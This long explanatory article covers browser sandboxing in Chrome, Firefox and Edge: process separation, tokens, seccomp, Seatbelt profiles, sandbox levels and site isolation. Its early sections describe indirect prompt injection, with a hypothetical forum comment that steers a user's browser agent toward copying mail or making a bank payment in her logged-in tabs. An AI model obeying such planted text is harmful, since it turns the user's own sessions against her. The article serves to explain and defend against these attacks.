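# Browser sandboxes in Chrome, Firefox and Edge, and attacks on the browser's AI assistant

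## Processes, origins and assistants: the background

A browser sandbox is a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on the parts of a web browser that handle web pages. Chrome, Firefox and Edge all enable one by default. Inside it, the code that displays a page has almost no access to the user's files, devices or other programs, even if an attacker takes control of that code. Chrome has had a sandbox since its release in 2008. Since 2025 the three browsers have also included AI assistants, which read the page the user is looking at and in some cases click and type on the user's behalf. Attackers can now target the language model that reads a page as well as the code that displays it.

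### One program, many processes

Microsoft's *About Processes and Threads* defines a process, "in the simplest terms", as an executing program. According to the same document, each process has its own range of memory addresses, code, list of open system objects (such as files) and security context, which is the identity and rights that the operating system checks whenever the process requests something. Because processes have separate memory, a fault in one does not normally corrupt another. The operating system can also open a file for one process and refuse it to another, even if the same person started both, because each has its own security context.

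Most browsers before 2008 ran everything in one process. Google builds Chrome and Microsoft builds Edge on the open-source project Chromium, whose *Multi-process Architecture* compares the browsers of around 2006 to old single-user operating systems, where one misbehaving application could crash the whole machine. In a browser, the failure usually came from the rendering engine, which turns a page's HTML, style sheets and scripts into what appears on the screen. The engine is large and constantly changing, and nearly all its input comes from untrusted sources. A single bug in it could close every open tab. Security was a worse problem. Charlie Reis explained in Chromium Blog's *Multi-process Architecture* (2008) that a page exploiting a flaw in the engine could often take over the entire computer.

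Chromium's developers consider it nearly impossible to write a rendering engine without such flaws, so they moved the engine into processes with very few rights. The *browser process*, which is the trusted main process, runs with the user's ordinary rights and manages the windows and tabs. In the 2008 design, it also handled all communication with the disk, the network, the keyboard and the display. It leaves parsing and drawing web content to the *renderers*, restricted processes that each handle one or more pages and run their scripts.

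Firefox has the same division, but calls its browser process the "parent process" and its renderers "content processes". According to Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Process model*, the parent process has no sandbox, so it should only run trusted code. As a safeguard, Firefox crashes if anything tries to load web content in the parent process, according to Mozilla's *Process Model*.

Because the browser is split into processes, a page constantly needs resources that its renderer may not access directly. The renderer has to get them by sending messages to other processes. In Chromium, most of these messages go through a system called Mojo, and each document in a renderer has a counterpart object in the browser process that handles messages about it.

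When a page includes a photograph, the renderer finds the photograph's address in the HTML but cannot open a network connection itself. It sends a request to the network service, which in today's Chromium is a separate process from the browser process. The network service fetches the file and passes the bytes back to the renderer, which decodes them into a picture. Mouse clicks and keystrokes go from the operating system to the browser process, then to the renderer of the active page.

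Sandboxing helps only if the trusted side checks what it receives. If a renderer cannot open a private file but can have the browser process open it on request, the sandbox does not protect that file. Mozilla therefore treats the parent process's checks as a critical part of the sandbox. Similarly, one of the design principles in Chromium's *Sandbox* is to assume that sandboxed code is malicious practically from the moment it starts.

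### Origins, and what a page may read

The sandbox separates web pages from the computer, and an older rule separates web pages from each other by *origin*. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address. In `https://en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Web_browser`, the scheme is `https` and the host name is `en.wikipedia.org`. The address gives no port, so the browser uses 443, the standard port for `https`. The rest of the address, the path, is not part of the origin, so every article in the English Wikipedia has the same origin. The German Wikipedia at `de.wikipedia.org` has a different one, and so would an unencrypted `http` copy of the English site.

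An origin includes the scheme because someone on the same network can tamper with an unencrypted page. If `http` and `https` counted as one origin, the tampered page could access the encrypted one. Leaving out the path has a drawback, which Barth illustrates with a university that hosts all its students' home pages under one host name. All the students' sites then share an origin.

Under the *same-origin policy*, scripts from one origin may not read the content of another. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, a chapter of the HTML standard, gives the example of a script on a bank's page that tries to examine a page from a charity's site. The browser refuses and reports a security error. The details vary so much between browser features that W3C's *Same Origin Policy* begins by stating that no single such policy exists. Their common purpose is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites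 interfering in their sessions elsewhere.

The rule generally forbids a page from reading data from another origin unless the other site opts in, but it generally allows the page to send requests there. A page may submit a form to another site, link to it, show its images or put it in a frame. Barth points out that browsers could not forbid all such requests, since a browser that did so could not follow a hyperlink to another origin.

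The operating system enforces the sandbox, while the browser's own code enforces the same-origin policy. Some of that code runs inside the renderer, so an attacker who controls the renderer can bypass it. Browser makers address this weakness with site isolation, which keeps each web site in its own process.

### What "logged in" means

A web server cannot link a visitor's requests to each other unless they carry something that identifies the visitor. This is usually a cookie, a short piece of text that the server sends once and the browser returns with later requests. *Cookies*, the current draft of the specification (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), gives the example of a cookie named SID with the value 31d4d96e407aad42. The value is a session identifier, a key with no meaning in itself under which the server stores information about the visitor, including, after a correct password, whose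 account it is.

To a site, "logged in" means that a request arrived with a session cookie the site has tied to an account. The server receives no information about who moved the mouse or why. Bingler and colleagues suggest two weeks as a reasonable life for a session identifier, so a person may stay logged in for many days without typing a password.

Security engineers call this kind of right *ambient authority* because it comes with every request, whether or not the person behind the request should have it. Suppose a hostile page makes the browser send a request to a bank. The page cannot read the bank's cookie, but the browser may attach it automatically. In the words of the specification, the browser might "supply the authorization for a resource designated by the attacker". This attack is called cross-site request forgery. It is an example of an old problem in computer security, the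 *confused deputy*, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Sites can defend against the attack, for example by marking a cookie so that browsers withhold it from requests that start on another site.

### Memory bugs and the way out of the sandbox

Much of a browser's code is written in C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand. A mistake may make the program write past the end of a block of memory or keep using a block after releasing it. The second error is called a *use-after-free*. The memory system reuses the released space for something else, but an old pointer still refers to it. An attacker who can choose what fills that space can make the program treat the attacker's data as its own, and a skilled attacker can use this to control which instructions the processor runs next. This kind of attack is called a *memory-safety exploit*.

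Such bugs are common. In 2020, Chromium's developers published a review of 912 bugs of high or critical severity found since 2015. Chromium's *Memory safety* reports that around 70% were memory-safety problems, and that half of these were use-after-free bugs. The figures are old, but they explain why Chromium's architects always assumed that such bugs would exist and relied on the sandbox to limit what an attacker could do with one.

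A *compromised renderer* is one in which an attacker already runs their own machine code. Checks inside the process cannot enforce the same-origin policy against this code, because it can bypass them, but the sandbox can still restrict it. The sandbox's stated aim is to give "hard guarantees" about what code can do whatever its input, and in particular to prevent it from making lasting changes to the computer or reading confidential information.

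After compromising the renderer, the attacker needs at least one more exploit, a *sandbox escape*, to gain rights outside the restricted process. The escape can use a bug in the operating system. Chromium acknowledges that if a Windows flaw lets programs skip the normal security checks, malware in a renderer can use it too, because there is no practical way to stop sandboxed code from calling Windows services. The escape can also use a mistake in the browser process or another privileged helper that makes it accept a message it should refuse or mishandle the data inside.

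(The HTML standard also uses the word "sandbox" for a set of limits that a site can place on a frame in its own page. Here the word always means the operating-system restrictions on a process.)

### Assistants, agents and injected instructions

An AI assistant in a browser consists of a panel where the user types, a model, and browser code that gives the model page content and carries out its actions. Together these are called the *AI feature layer*. Some assistants only read a page and answer questions about it. A *browser agent* can also act in the browser, for example by clicking, typing and going to new addresses. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025), by Nathan Parker of the Chrome security team, explains that in Google's agent a planning model reads the page content and decides on the next action, which the browser then carries out.

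The model receives the user's request as text and the page as text or a picture of text. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by placing text in content the model reads so that the model takes it as an instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, describe the underlying fault as an agent misinterpreting data as additional instructions. When the text comes from a web page rather than from the person typing in the panel, the attack is usually called *indirect* prompt injection. Parker calls it the primary new threat to all browsers with agents, and warns that it can come from malicious sites and from user reviews and other material that visitors write. An attacker may therefore need only an account on someone else's site.

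What an injected instruction can achieve depends on what the agent is allowed to do. A *permitted capability* is an action the browser already allows the user or the agent to take, so it breaks no access check. Examples are opening a mailbox where the user is logged in, or filling in a form and pressing its button. Using an injected instruction to misuse these capabilities is close to the confused deputy problem, except that the deputy can now read, plan and take many steps in a row.

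### Ana and the forum comment

Ana has three tabs open in an up-to-date browser with default settings. She is logged in to her mail in the first and her bank in the second, so the browser holds a session cookie for each. In the third, she has just opened a hobby forum thread that contains a malicious comment. The forum itself is legitimate. It lets members post text and pictures but strips out scripts, because a script in a comment would run with the full authority of the forum's origin.

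In attack A, the hostile comment includes a deliberately malformed image that triggers a memory bug when Ana's renderer decodes it. The same-origin policy gives an image no authority, but the renderer still has to process every byte of it. Ana only has to open the page. The attacker wants the documents and saved passwords on her computer, and wants to install a program that remains there after she closes the browser. Failing that, the attacker would settle for the contents of her mail and bank pages. The attack has to get the file into the renderer, trigger the bug, run the attacker's code there, and then reach something outside that process.

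In attack B the comment is well-formed plain text, and the renderer displays it like any other comment. It is addressed to Ana's assistant, an agent that can click and type in her browser. Ana has to take one more step than in attack A, which is to make the ordinary request that the assistant summarise the thread. The attacker wants to use her accounts rather than get her files, and might try to copy a private message from her mailbox or make a payment from her bank. For the attack to succeed, the AI feature layer has to pass the comment to the model, the model has to take it as an instruction, and the agent has to act on it in a tab where Ana is logged in.

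Which of these attacks does a default sandbox stop, and at which step?

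## 2008 to 2022: cutting web pages off from the operating system

The decisive step in Attack A comes when the attacker's code is running in Ana's renderer and has to reach something outside it. Google's engineers had planned for this before they released Chrome. According to Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008), they built the sandbox to contain exploits in HTML rendering and JavaScript, two of attackers' most popular targets.

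Chromium's developers assume that sandboxed code is malicious, so they cannot rely on any check inside a renderer. The operating system or another process has to enforce every restriction.

The team also chose to apply an unusually strict form of the checks Windows already runs on every program, rather than invent its own security system. The Windows sandbox installs no kernel driver and needs no administrator rights.

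In Chromium's terms, the controlling process is the *broker* and the restricted one is the *target*. Chrome's broker is always the browser process, which starts each renderer, sets the renderer's restrictions and carries out permitted operations for it.

### The restricted token

When Ana starts an ordinary program, Windows gives it an *access token*, which Chromium's team compared to an ID card. The token lists the program's owner, the owner's groups and any special privileges. Files, registry keys and many other objects have a *security descriptor*, which lists what particular users and groups may do with the object. When a process tries to open one of these objects, Windows compares the token with the descriptor and grants or refuses access.

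Before starting a renderer, Chrome removes every privilege from this token and marks every identity on it as "deny only", except the identifier of the current login session. Windows can use a deny-only identity to refuse a request but not to grant one.

Chrome also makes the token a *restricted token*, so Windows checks access twice, once against the ordinary list of identities and once against a second list. Both checks must succeed. Chrome puts only the null identifier, S-1-0-0, on the second list. Nobody gives this identifier permission to use anything, so the second check fails even when the first succeeds. According to Chromium, it is "near impossible" to find an existing object that Windows will open for a process with this token.

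A token cannot protect things that have no working security descriptor. The FAT32 file system, which many USB sticks use, does not support descriptors, so malicious code in a renderer can read and change files there if it can guess their location. In 2008, Chromium's team also warned that some software vendors mistakenly give everyone full access to their files, and that the sandbox could not protect most of these. According to Chromium's current documentation, however, even an unprotected file is out of reach as long as the disk's root directory has some protection. Certain kinds of shared memory remain exposed.

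On Windows XP, malicious code in a renderer might also have been able to exchange data with any host, regardless of the renderer's token. On newer versions of Windows, Chromium gives the renderer the attributes of an *App Container*, a Windows feature for confining applications, but none of the permissions that usually go with it, so Windows blocks the renderer from using the network.

### Windows, screens and keystrokes

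Windows does not check a program's token when the program reads the clipboard or the screen. Without further restrictions, a compromised renderer could copy what Ana sees when she opens a confidential document in another program.

Chrome therefore runs each renderer in its own *job object*, a Windows container that applies limits to the processes inside it. Chrome's limits stop a renderer from reading or writing the clipboard, using windows that belong to programs outside the job, or installing global hooks that let one program watch another's input. The renderer also cannot change the display settings or start another process. Job objects can also cap processor time and memory, but Chrome does not use them for this, so they do not stop a hostile page from slowing the computer down.

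The third mechanism is a separate *desktop*. In Windows, a desktop is a space that contains windows, and a normal installation has at least two, one for ordinary work and one for the login screen. Programs on the same desktop can send messages to each other's windows without any security check. In "shatter" attacks, a program with few rights used such messages to take control of one with more. Windows does not allow messages to cross from one desktop to another, so Chromium puts its renderers on an extra desktop that never appears on the screen. From there, a renderer cannot take pictures of Ana's screen or record what she types in other programs. The extra desktop uses about 4 megabytes of memory.

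### Integrity levels and the Windows kernel

Windows Vista added *integrity levels*, which rank processes and objects, from lowest to highest, as untrusted, low, medium, high or system. By default, a process can read an object with a higher level but not write to it. Most desktop programs, including the browser process, run at medium. Chrome's graphics process runs at low and its renderers run at untrusted.

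Integrity levels alone would do little to keep Ana's files secret, since even a process at the low level, which Internet Explorer used for its protected mode, can read most files on the computer. In Chrome, the restricted token already blocks such reads, and Chromium's developers describe the integrity level as somewhat redundant. They keep it as an extra layer because it has no visible downside.

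A renderer still has to call the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, for basic services such as memory, so a kernel bug can offer a way out of the sandbox. The kernel component win32k.sys, which handles windows and graphics, is particularly risky. Mozilla's engineers say that Microsoft probably moved much of this code into the kernel in the mid-1990s to make it faster, and that attackers have traditionally used it to escape sandboxes. Windows 8 introduced a switch that lets a program give up all access to these functions, and Chromium now sets it for its renderers. Browser developers call this *win32k lockdown*.

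Chromium also uses several other Windows settings, which it calls process mitigations. One prevents a renderer from loading program libraries that lack a valid signature. This hinders attackers and keeps out libraries that other software, often antivirus products, tries to insert into the browser. Such libraries can crash a renderer or, at worst, let malware escape the sandbox. Another setting repeats the ban on starting new processes, because attackers have found ways to break out of job objects.

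Some mitigations conflict with the way browsers work. *Arbitrary Code Guard* stops a process from creating new machine code in memory or changing existing code, which many exploits need to do. However, browsers normally speed up JavaScript with a *just-in-time compiler*, which translates scripts into machine code while the page is running. Chromium therefore enables the guard by default only in renderers that do not use the compiler.

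None of these restrictions can apply in full while a renderer is starting, because Windows loads many files during startup, most of which Microsoft does not document. Chromium gives the renderer's first thread a second, more powerful token for this period. The renderer permanently discards that token when it has finished starting up. Chromium's developers warn that any sensitive file or object must be closed before then. Windows checks access when a process opens an object, so a *handle*, the reference through which the process uses an open object, keeps working after the token is gone. An attacker could use a forgotten handle to escape the sandbox.

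### The broker and its rules

A program that cannot open anything is of little use, so the broker can add rules that allow exceptions before it starts a renderer. These rules can cover files, registry keys, named pipes (channels between programs), the creation of processes, and the objects that programs use to coordinate their work. Chromium's documentation gives the example of a rule that lets a sandboxed process read, but not write to, files in a log folder whose names match a pattern. The broker cannot change the rules while the process is running.

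The sandbox intercepts certain Windows calls in the target and forwards them to the broker, which checks them against the rules. The broker can then make the call for the target, make it with different parameters or refuse it. Interception lets older code run in the sandbox without changes. An attacker who calls Windows directly gains nothing, because Windows then applies the restricted token. The target also checks the rules before sending a request, but only to save time, and security depends on the broker's check.

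This channel is separate from Mojo, and the browser process has to check the requests that arrive through Mojo too.

### The tax file

Suppose the malformed image in attack A has triggered its bug, and the attacker's code is running in the renderer that displays the forum. Ana uses Chrome on Windows and keeps her tax return in her Documents folder as `tax-2025.pdf`. The attacker has guessed the full path.

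The code tries to open the file. The file's security descriptor typically grants access to Ana, administrators and the system account. The renderer's token still contains Ana's identity, but only as a deny-only entry, so it cannot satisfy the first check. The token's second list contains only the null identifier, which is not in the descriptor, so the second check fails too and Windows refuses to open the file.

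The attacker can then send the request to the broker. The broker has all of Ana's rights and could open the file, but it first looks for a rule that covers the path. A browser doesn't need a rule for its user's documents, so the broker also refuses.

The renderer also cannot start another program to read the file, because its job object allows only one process. If Ana has the tax return open in a PDF reader, the separate desktop hides that window from the renderer. If she copies a number from it, the job object stops the renderer from reading the clipboard. The attacker now needs a bug in Windows, the browser process or another helper. However, the token would not protect the file if Ana kept it on a FAT32 stick.

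A few days later, Ana wants to upload the tax return to her accountant's site. The renderer showing that site has the same restrictions as the forum's, so it cannot open the file. When she clicks the upload button, the renderer sends the browser process a request to let her choose a file. The browser process runs with her ordinary rights, so the file window it displays can list her documents. She selects the tax return, and the browser process opens it and gives the renderer access to only that file.

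On Windows, Chromium generally makes such a transfer by duplicating a handle. The browser process opens an object and creates a copy of the handle in the renderer, which can then use an object it could not have opened itself. According to the Chromium project, a renderer receives almost all its resources this way. In Firefox, the parent process similarly handles restricted processes' requests for privileged resources.

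The path to the file has to come from Ana's choice in the window, because otherwise a compromised renderer could supply the path to the tax return. The renderer also cannot press the "Open" button, because the window belongs to a process outside its job object. A compromised renderer could still request the file window at a misleading moment, and Ana might pick something valuable. If she did, the sandbox would not protect that file, because she would have given it to the page.

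### Linux: an empty directory and a list of calls

Linux has no restricted tokens, so Chromium combines two other mechanisms. Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes them as a layer that removes access to most resources and a layer that limits which parts of the kernel a renderer can reach.

The first layer uses *namespaces*, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of part of the system. A renderer in a new process namespace cannot see processes outside it, and a new network namespace leaves the renderer with no direct connection to the network. The sandbox also changes the renderer's root directory, the starting point for every file path, to an empty directory that it cannot write to. If Ana used Linux, her tax return might be at `/home/ana/Documents/tax-2025.pdf`. Windows finds the file and refuses access, but on Linux the renderer has no `/home` directory to look in.

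Creating namespaces originally required administrator rights. Chromium therefore installed a small helper program with those rights, which set up the namespaces and then returned to the ordinary rights of the user running the browser. According to Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox*, this method provides better protection on newer kernels. Later kernels let ordinary users create namespaces, and since version 43 Chromium has used this feature instead of the helper where available.

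The second layer is *seccomp-BPF*, which filters *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the kernel. According to Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Seccomp*, the original seccomp allowed a process only a handful of calls, such as those for reading and writing data it already had open. The process could not even allocate memory in the usual way. With seccomp-BPF, developers write their own filter as a small program, which the kernel runs on every system call. The filter runs before the kernel code that carries out the call, so blocking a call also keeps attackers from reaching bugs in that code.

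The developers have to know every system call that the sandboxed code might make, including calls from libraries they did not write. If they fail to allow one that a page needs, something breaks. When the filter catches a disallowed call, the kernel can send the process a signal rather than simply refuse the call. Code in the process can then report an error, imitate the call or ask a broker to perform it.

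Chromium needs both layers because the filter can check only a system call's number and raw arguments. It cannot follow a pointer to the name of the file that the process is trying to open. A request that looks ordinary can be dangerous if the file is in `/proc`, a directory through which Linux exposes information about running processes. A renderer might use it to interfere with another process that has more rights. The first layer hides those processes and files, so the filter does not have to recognise every such request.

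Chromium used two other Linux security systems, SELinux and AppArmor, but has dropped both. Its developers would like to use Landlock, a newer one, but have not yet adopted it.

### macOS: a written profile

On macOS, Chromium uses a system feature that developers often call *Seatbelt*. Seatbelt differs from Apple's App Sandbox, which applies to programs from the App Store. With Seatbelt, a process confines itself by giving the operating system a profile that lists what it and its child processes may do.

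Developers write the profiles in a small programming language. A very simple one looks like this:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow file-read* (subpath "/Library/Fonts"))
```

The second line forbids everything, and the third lets the process read files in one folder of fonts. The process could not open Ana's tax return because no line allows it. Apple does not publish documentation for the language, so browser developers have had to rely on unofficial guides and their own notes.

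Timing was a problem on macOS, as it was on Windows. Chromium's *OSX Sandboxing Design* notes that a file opened before the sandbox starts remains usable afterwards. Chromium originally used this in a "warm-up" phase, in which a renderer called Apple's system libraries so that they would open the resources they needed before it entered the sandbox. But Chromium's developers did not know exactly which resources the libraries opened, and these changed with every new version of macOS.

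*Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc*, by the Chromium engineers kerrnel and rsesek, describes how the project removed this phase. Chromium now starts each restricted process as a program with almost no code. The program receives its profile from the browser process, applies it and only then loads the browser's main library, which loads Apple's libraries. The order matters because some of these libraries open files or connect to system services as soon as they load.

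If Apple changes what a library needs, the new method's stricter profile may block it and break a browser feature. But the developers have an explicit list of what each process can reach and can review it for every version of macOS. The design covers every type of restricted process except the graphics process, which still uses the older method. Chromium has separate profiles for different jobs, including one for renderers and one for the process that runs AI models on the user's computer.

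### Firefox, level by level

Mozilla added its restrictions in numbered steps, which it calls *sandbox levels*. Each level keeps the restrictions of the one before it and adds more. The levels differ between operating systems, so level 3 on macOS and level 3 on Linux are different sets of rules. The following table is based mainly on Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox*.

| System | Level | What the level adds for a renderer |
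|---|---|---|
| Windows | 6 | Strict job object, separate desktop, limited token, low integrity level, win32k lockdown |
| Windows | 7 | Untrusted integrity level once the process has started |
| Windows | 8 | A stricter token |
| macOS | 1 | No writing to most of the file system |
| macOS | 2 | No reading of the user's Library folder or most of the Firefox profile |
| macOS | 3 | No reading of most other files, including the rest of the home folder |
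| Linux | 1 | Many system calls blocked, including those that start processes |
| Linux | 2 | No writing to most of the file system |
| Linux | 3 | No reading of most of the file system |
| Linux | 4 | No network access, a changed root directory, namespaces where available |

Mozilla enabled its first macOS sandbox for renderers in Firefox 52 (2017). It used level 1, which protected files from changes but not from being read, so a compromised renderer could have copied Ana's tax return. Level 2 protected the Firefox profile, where the browser keeps data such as cookies and saved passwords, but her Documents folder was still readable. Renderers were not blocked from reading the tax return until level 3, which Mozilla's table dates to Firefox 56 later that year.

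Even at level 3, Mozilla's current macOS profile allows a renderer to read the metadata of any file on the disk, including its size and date. An attacker who guessed the right path could therefore confirm that `tax-2025.pdf` exists without being able to open it. Mozilla also makes an exception for pages that the user opens from the local disk, which load in a separate process that may read all files. An ordinary renderer may not load these local pages, although they may load content from the web.

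On Linux, sandbox level 4 in Firefox 60 (2018) stopped renderers from connecting directly to the internet or to most local services, according to OSNews' *Linux sandboxing improvements in Firefox 60*. Until then, a compromised renderer could have bypassed the user's proxy settings and revealed the computer's real network address. Mozilla's Linux filter also denies a process all file access unless the process has a broker that can open files for it.

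Firefox's Windows sandbox uses the same mechanisms as Chrome's, but Mozilla took longer to reach similar settings. Tom25519 pointed out in the bug report *Ship untrusted integrity on content process and extension process for Windows* that Chrome already ran renderers at the untrusted integrity level, and suggested that Firefox do the same. Mozilla had long planned this change and released it in Firefox 128 (2024).

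The stricter token of level 8 was harder to introduce. In *Windows content process sandbox strengthening*, Owen (2024) announced in June that Firefox's test version, Nightly, would start using it. He said the token removes read access to nearly everything that an access list protects. Mozilla then withdrew the change because of problems with performance and encrypted video, and Owen announced a second attempt in August.

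### Taking graphics away from Firefox's renderers

Mozilla introduced win32k lockdown for renderers in Firefox 100 (2022), after around four years of work on the browser's internal boundaries. The Windows switch is simple to set, but Firefox's renderers relied on the functions it blocks for much of their work, so Mozilla's engineers had to move or replace each use.

Firefox's engineers first moved page drawing to the graphics process. For Canvas, a feature that lets web pages draw their own pictures, Firefox began to record the page's drawing commands in the renderer and replay them in the graphics process. For three-dimensional graphics, the engineers had to add new checks between the two processes, because a compromised renderer could otherwise have sent harmful commands to the graphics process and attacked the same Windows code from there.

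Some of Firefox's dependencies on Windows were less obvious. Firefox had used Windows to draw buttons and text fields on pages that did not style their own, so Mozilla wrote its own versions. When the engineers ran tests with the functions blocked, Firefox crashed on text in certain languages. It had relied on Windows to find line breaks in Thai, Lao, Tibetan and Khmer, and Windows used win32k.sys to find them. Firefox now sends these requests to another process and caches the results.

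The work also made parts of Firefox faster. Mozilla measured a gain of about 15% in opening new tabs, because renderers no longer loaded certain Windows libraries. The same separation allowed Firefox 95 to cut renderers off from WindowServer, the macOS service that manages windows. Firefox 99 removed the renderers' connection to X11, an older Linux display system with weak protection between programs.

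Moving this work leaves the risky code on the computer but adds a step for the attacker, who has to compromise the graphics process before reaching the Windows graphics functions. How much this helps depends on the graphics process's own sandbox, whose strength varies by operating system. Mozilla's *StaticPrefList.yaml*, a list of default settings in Firefox's source code, sets this sandbox to level 2 on Windows, 1 on macOS and 0 on Linux.

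### Which Firefox levels apply today

Mozilla's documentation is inconsistent about Firefox's sandbox levels. The status table in *Security/Sandbox* stops at Firefox 76, from 2020, and lists level 6 for Windows, 3 for macOS and 4 for Linux. A more recent table on the same page lists level 7 for the Windows release and 8 for Nightly.

In Firefox 148, Mozilla's source file *SandboxSettings.cpp* enforces a minimum sandbox level of 6 on Windows, even if the user sets a lower one. Level 8 drops to 7 if the user has moved certain work, such as video decoding, back into the renderers. On Linux, the code refers to a restriction, above level 5, on the special commands that a process can send to devices. The code also raises level 1 to level 2, because Mozilla's developers found the old level 1 "trivially escapable" and removed it.

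The default levels are in another file, `firefox.js`, which sets them separately for each operating system. In *Sandbox how many levels are there*, a Mozilla support forum thread from around the time of Firefox 136, a Windows user reported level 8 without having changed the setting. TyDraniu's reply confirmed 8 for Windows and gave 3 for macOS and 4 for Linux. A forum answer is weak evidence, but the Windows figure fits Mozilla's plan to introduce level 8, and 3 is the highest level in the current macOS profile. The Linux figure may now be too low, since the newer code has higher levels.

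Firefox's sandbox prevents a compromised renderer from reading most of the disk on macOS and Linux. On Windows, the strictest read protection requires sandbox level 8, so changing the settings that this level requires weakens the sandbox somewhat.

### Edge and its enhanced security mode

Microsoft built the original Edge on its own engine and replaced it with a Chromium-based version in January 2020. The new version inherits Chromium's division into processes and its sandbox code for Windows, macOS and Linux. An attacker trying to reach Ana's tax file would face the same obstacles in Edge as in Chrome. But Microsoft configures Edge itself, so Chromium's documents are a more reliable guide to the design of Edge's sandbox than to its default settings.

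Edge also offers an *enhanced security mode*, which users and administrators can control separately from the sandbox. It turns off the just-in-time compiler for JavaScript on sites the user rarely visits, or on all sites in a stricter setting. These compilers are complicated and have often had exploitable bugs. With the compiler off, a renderer can also use Arbitrary Code Guard, which prevents an attacker from creating new machine code in its memory. Pages with demanding scripts may run more slowly in this mode.

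This mode works at an earlier step of attack A than the sandbox. It makes some bugs unavailable to attackers and others harder to exploit, so fewer attacks take over a renderer. If one does, the same token, job object and broker still protect the tax file. The mode would do little against Ana's malformed image if the bug is in the image decoder, because that attack can start without the JavaScript compiler.

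### The three browsers compared

Chromium's sandbox summary lists a different set of mechanisms for each operating system. Firefox uses the same basic mechanisms but configures them differently.

| Browser | Windows | macOS | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Restricted token, job object, separate desktop, untrusted integrity level, win32k lockdown | Seatbelt profile that denies by default, applied before the main code loads | Namespaces, empty root directory, seccomp-BPF |
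| Edge | Chromium's sandbox, plus enhanced security mode | Chromium's sandbox | Chromium's sandbox |
| Firefox | Same types of mechanism as Chrome; probably level 8, with a minimum of 6 | Seatbelt profile that denies by default; probably level 3 | seccomp-BPF with a file broker, changed root directory, namespaces where available; level 4 or higher |

These restrictions apply to renderers and, to varying degrees, to other helper processes. In all three browsers, the browser process keeps the user's ordinary rights because it has to save downloads, open the files that the user selects and start the other processes. On Windows, Chrome's browser process runs at the same medium integrity level as most desktop programs, so it can open Ana's tax return just as her PDF reader can.

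## From 2018: separating sites, and the exploits that still get through

The sandbox keeps attack A away from Ana's tax return, but the attacker also wanted her mail and bank pages, which are not on the disk. When Ana checks her account, her balance and recent payments are in the memory of the renderer that displays the bank's page. The operating system limits the renderer's access to the computer, but it does not distinguish between web sites. If the forum and the bank share a renderer, an attacker who controls it can read data from both sites.

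Until 2018, different sites in Chrome often shared a process. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* lists the usual causes. Chrome generally put a frame from another site in the same process as the page around it. It kept most link clicks and form submissions in the current process, even when they led to a different site, because the old and new pages might still need to exchange messages. It also reused processes when too many were running.

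Attackers could cause this on purpose by having a hostile page load a victim's site into its own renderer through a frame or a pop-up window (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, *Site Isolation*, 2019). This could work on Ana even if she didn't have her bank open in a tab, as long as she was logged in.

Putting the bank in another process would not have been enough either, because a compromised renderer can send false messages to the browser process. It could identify itself as the renderer displaying the bank and request the bank's cookies or Ana's saved password.

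### Spectre

Google's engineers had been working for years to separate sites when, in early 2018, researchers disclosed two hardware vulnerabilities called Spectre and Meltdown. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. A program can detect those traces by timing its own memory reads and use them to work out data it should not have access to.

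Researchers showed that ordinary JavaScript could do this to read anything in its own process, so the attacker no longer needed a malformed image or any other bug in the browser. A script on a page Ana visited could read her bank page if both pages were in the same renderer.

Browser makers responded by making their timers less precise and disabling features that scripts could use to build more precise ones. In Mozilla's *Introducing Firefox’s new Site Isolation Security Architecture*, Anny Gakhokidze describes the early countermeasures as temporary and harmful to performance. Browser makers could not fix the cause, because processors get much of their speed from this guessing. Their remaining option was to keep other sites' data out of the process.

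### How Chromium separates sites

Chromium separates pages by *site*, which is broader than an origin. A site consists of the scheme and the registered domain, so `https://bar.foo.example.com:8000` belongs to the site `https://example.com`. Separating origins would have broken many pages, because an old feature lets pages on different subdomains of one site agree to read each other's content. Reis and colleagues cite a figure of up to 13.4% of page loads using this feature. As a result, site isolation does not protect one subdomain of a site from another.

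The browser process locks each renderer to one site before loading any content in it, and the lock lasts until the renderer exits. When Ana follows a link from the forum to another site, the browser process switches the tab to a different renderer.

Frames were the hardest part. Suppose the forum page contains a video from another site. Chrome now runs the video's frame in a second renderer and leaves a placeholder, called a proxy, in the forum's renderer. The forum can use the proxy to send the frame a message or navigate it to a new address, as the web's rules allow, but it can't read the frame's content, which isn't in its renderer. A separate process combines the two parts into one picture, because a renderer that could see the finished page could copy the frame's contents from it. The browser process now has to handle even a word search on the page, since the matches must be collected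 from several renderers.

A page may also request images and scripts from other sites, so a hostile page could name Ana's bank statement as the source of an image. The statement is HTML, so the renderer would fail to display it, but the text would already be in its memory. Chromium therefore filters responses before they reach the renderer, a method first called Cross-Origin Read Blocking. The filter holds back HTML, XML and JSON from other sites, since these formats usually carry private data. Many servers label scripts as HTML by mistake, so the filter generally looks at the start of a file before blocking it. If it cannot confirm the type, it lets the file through.

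The browser process checks each renderer's requests against the site that renderer is locked to. A renderer locked to a forum's site cannot obtain a bank's cookies by naming the bank in a message. An uncompromised renderer would never send such a request, so the browser process can treat it as evidence of an attack and terminate the renderer.

The project took five years and changed or added about 450,000 lines of code. Reis and colleagues measured a memory overhead of 9 to 13% in practice, and pages loaded less than 2.25% more slowly. Google received nine reports of bugs that bypassed the same-origin policy in the six months before the release and two in the six months after, both of which site isolation already mitigated. Those numbers are small, but the engineers also found 94 similar bugs in Chrome's records for 2014 to 2018, which site isolation blocks if the data is of a kind it isolates.

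### Desktop and Android coverage

Chrome 67 turned on site isolation for all sites on desktop computers in mid-2018. At first this protected users against Spectre but not fully against a compromised renderer, because many of the browser process's checks were unfinished. According to the Chromium project, the desktop version protected against both attacks by Chrome 77. Edge builds on the same code.

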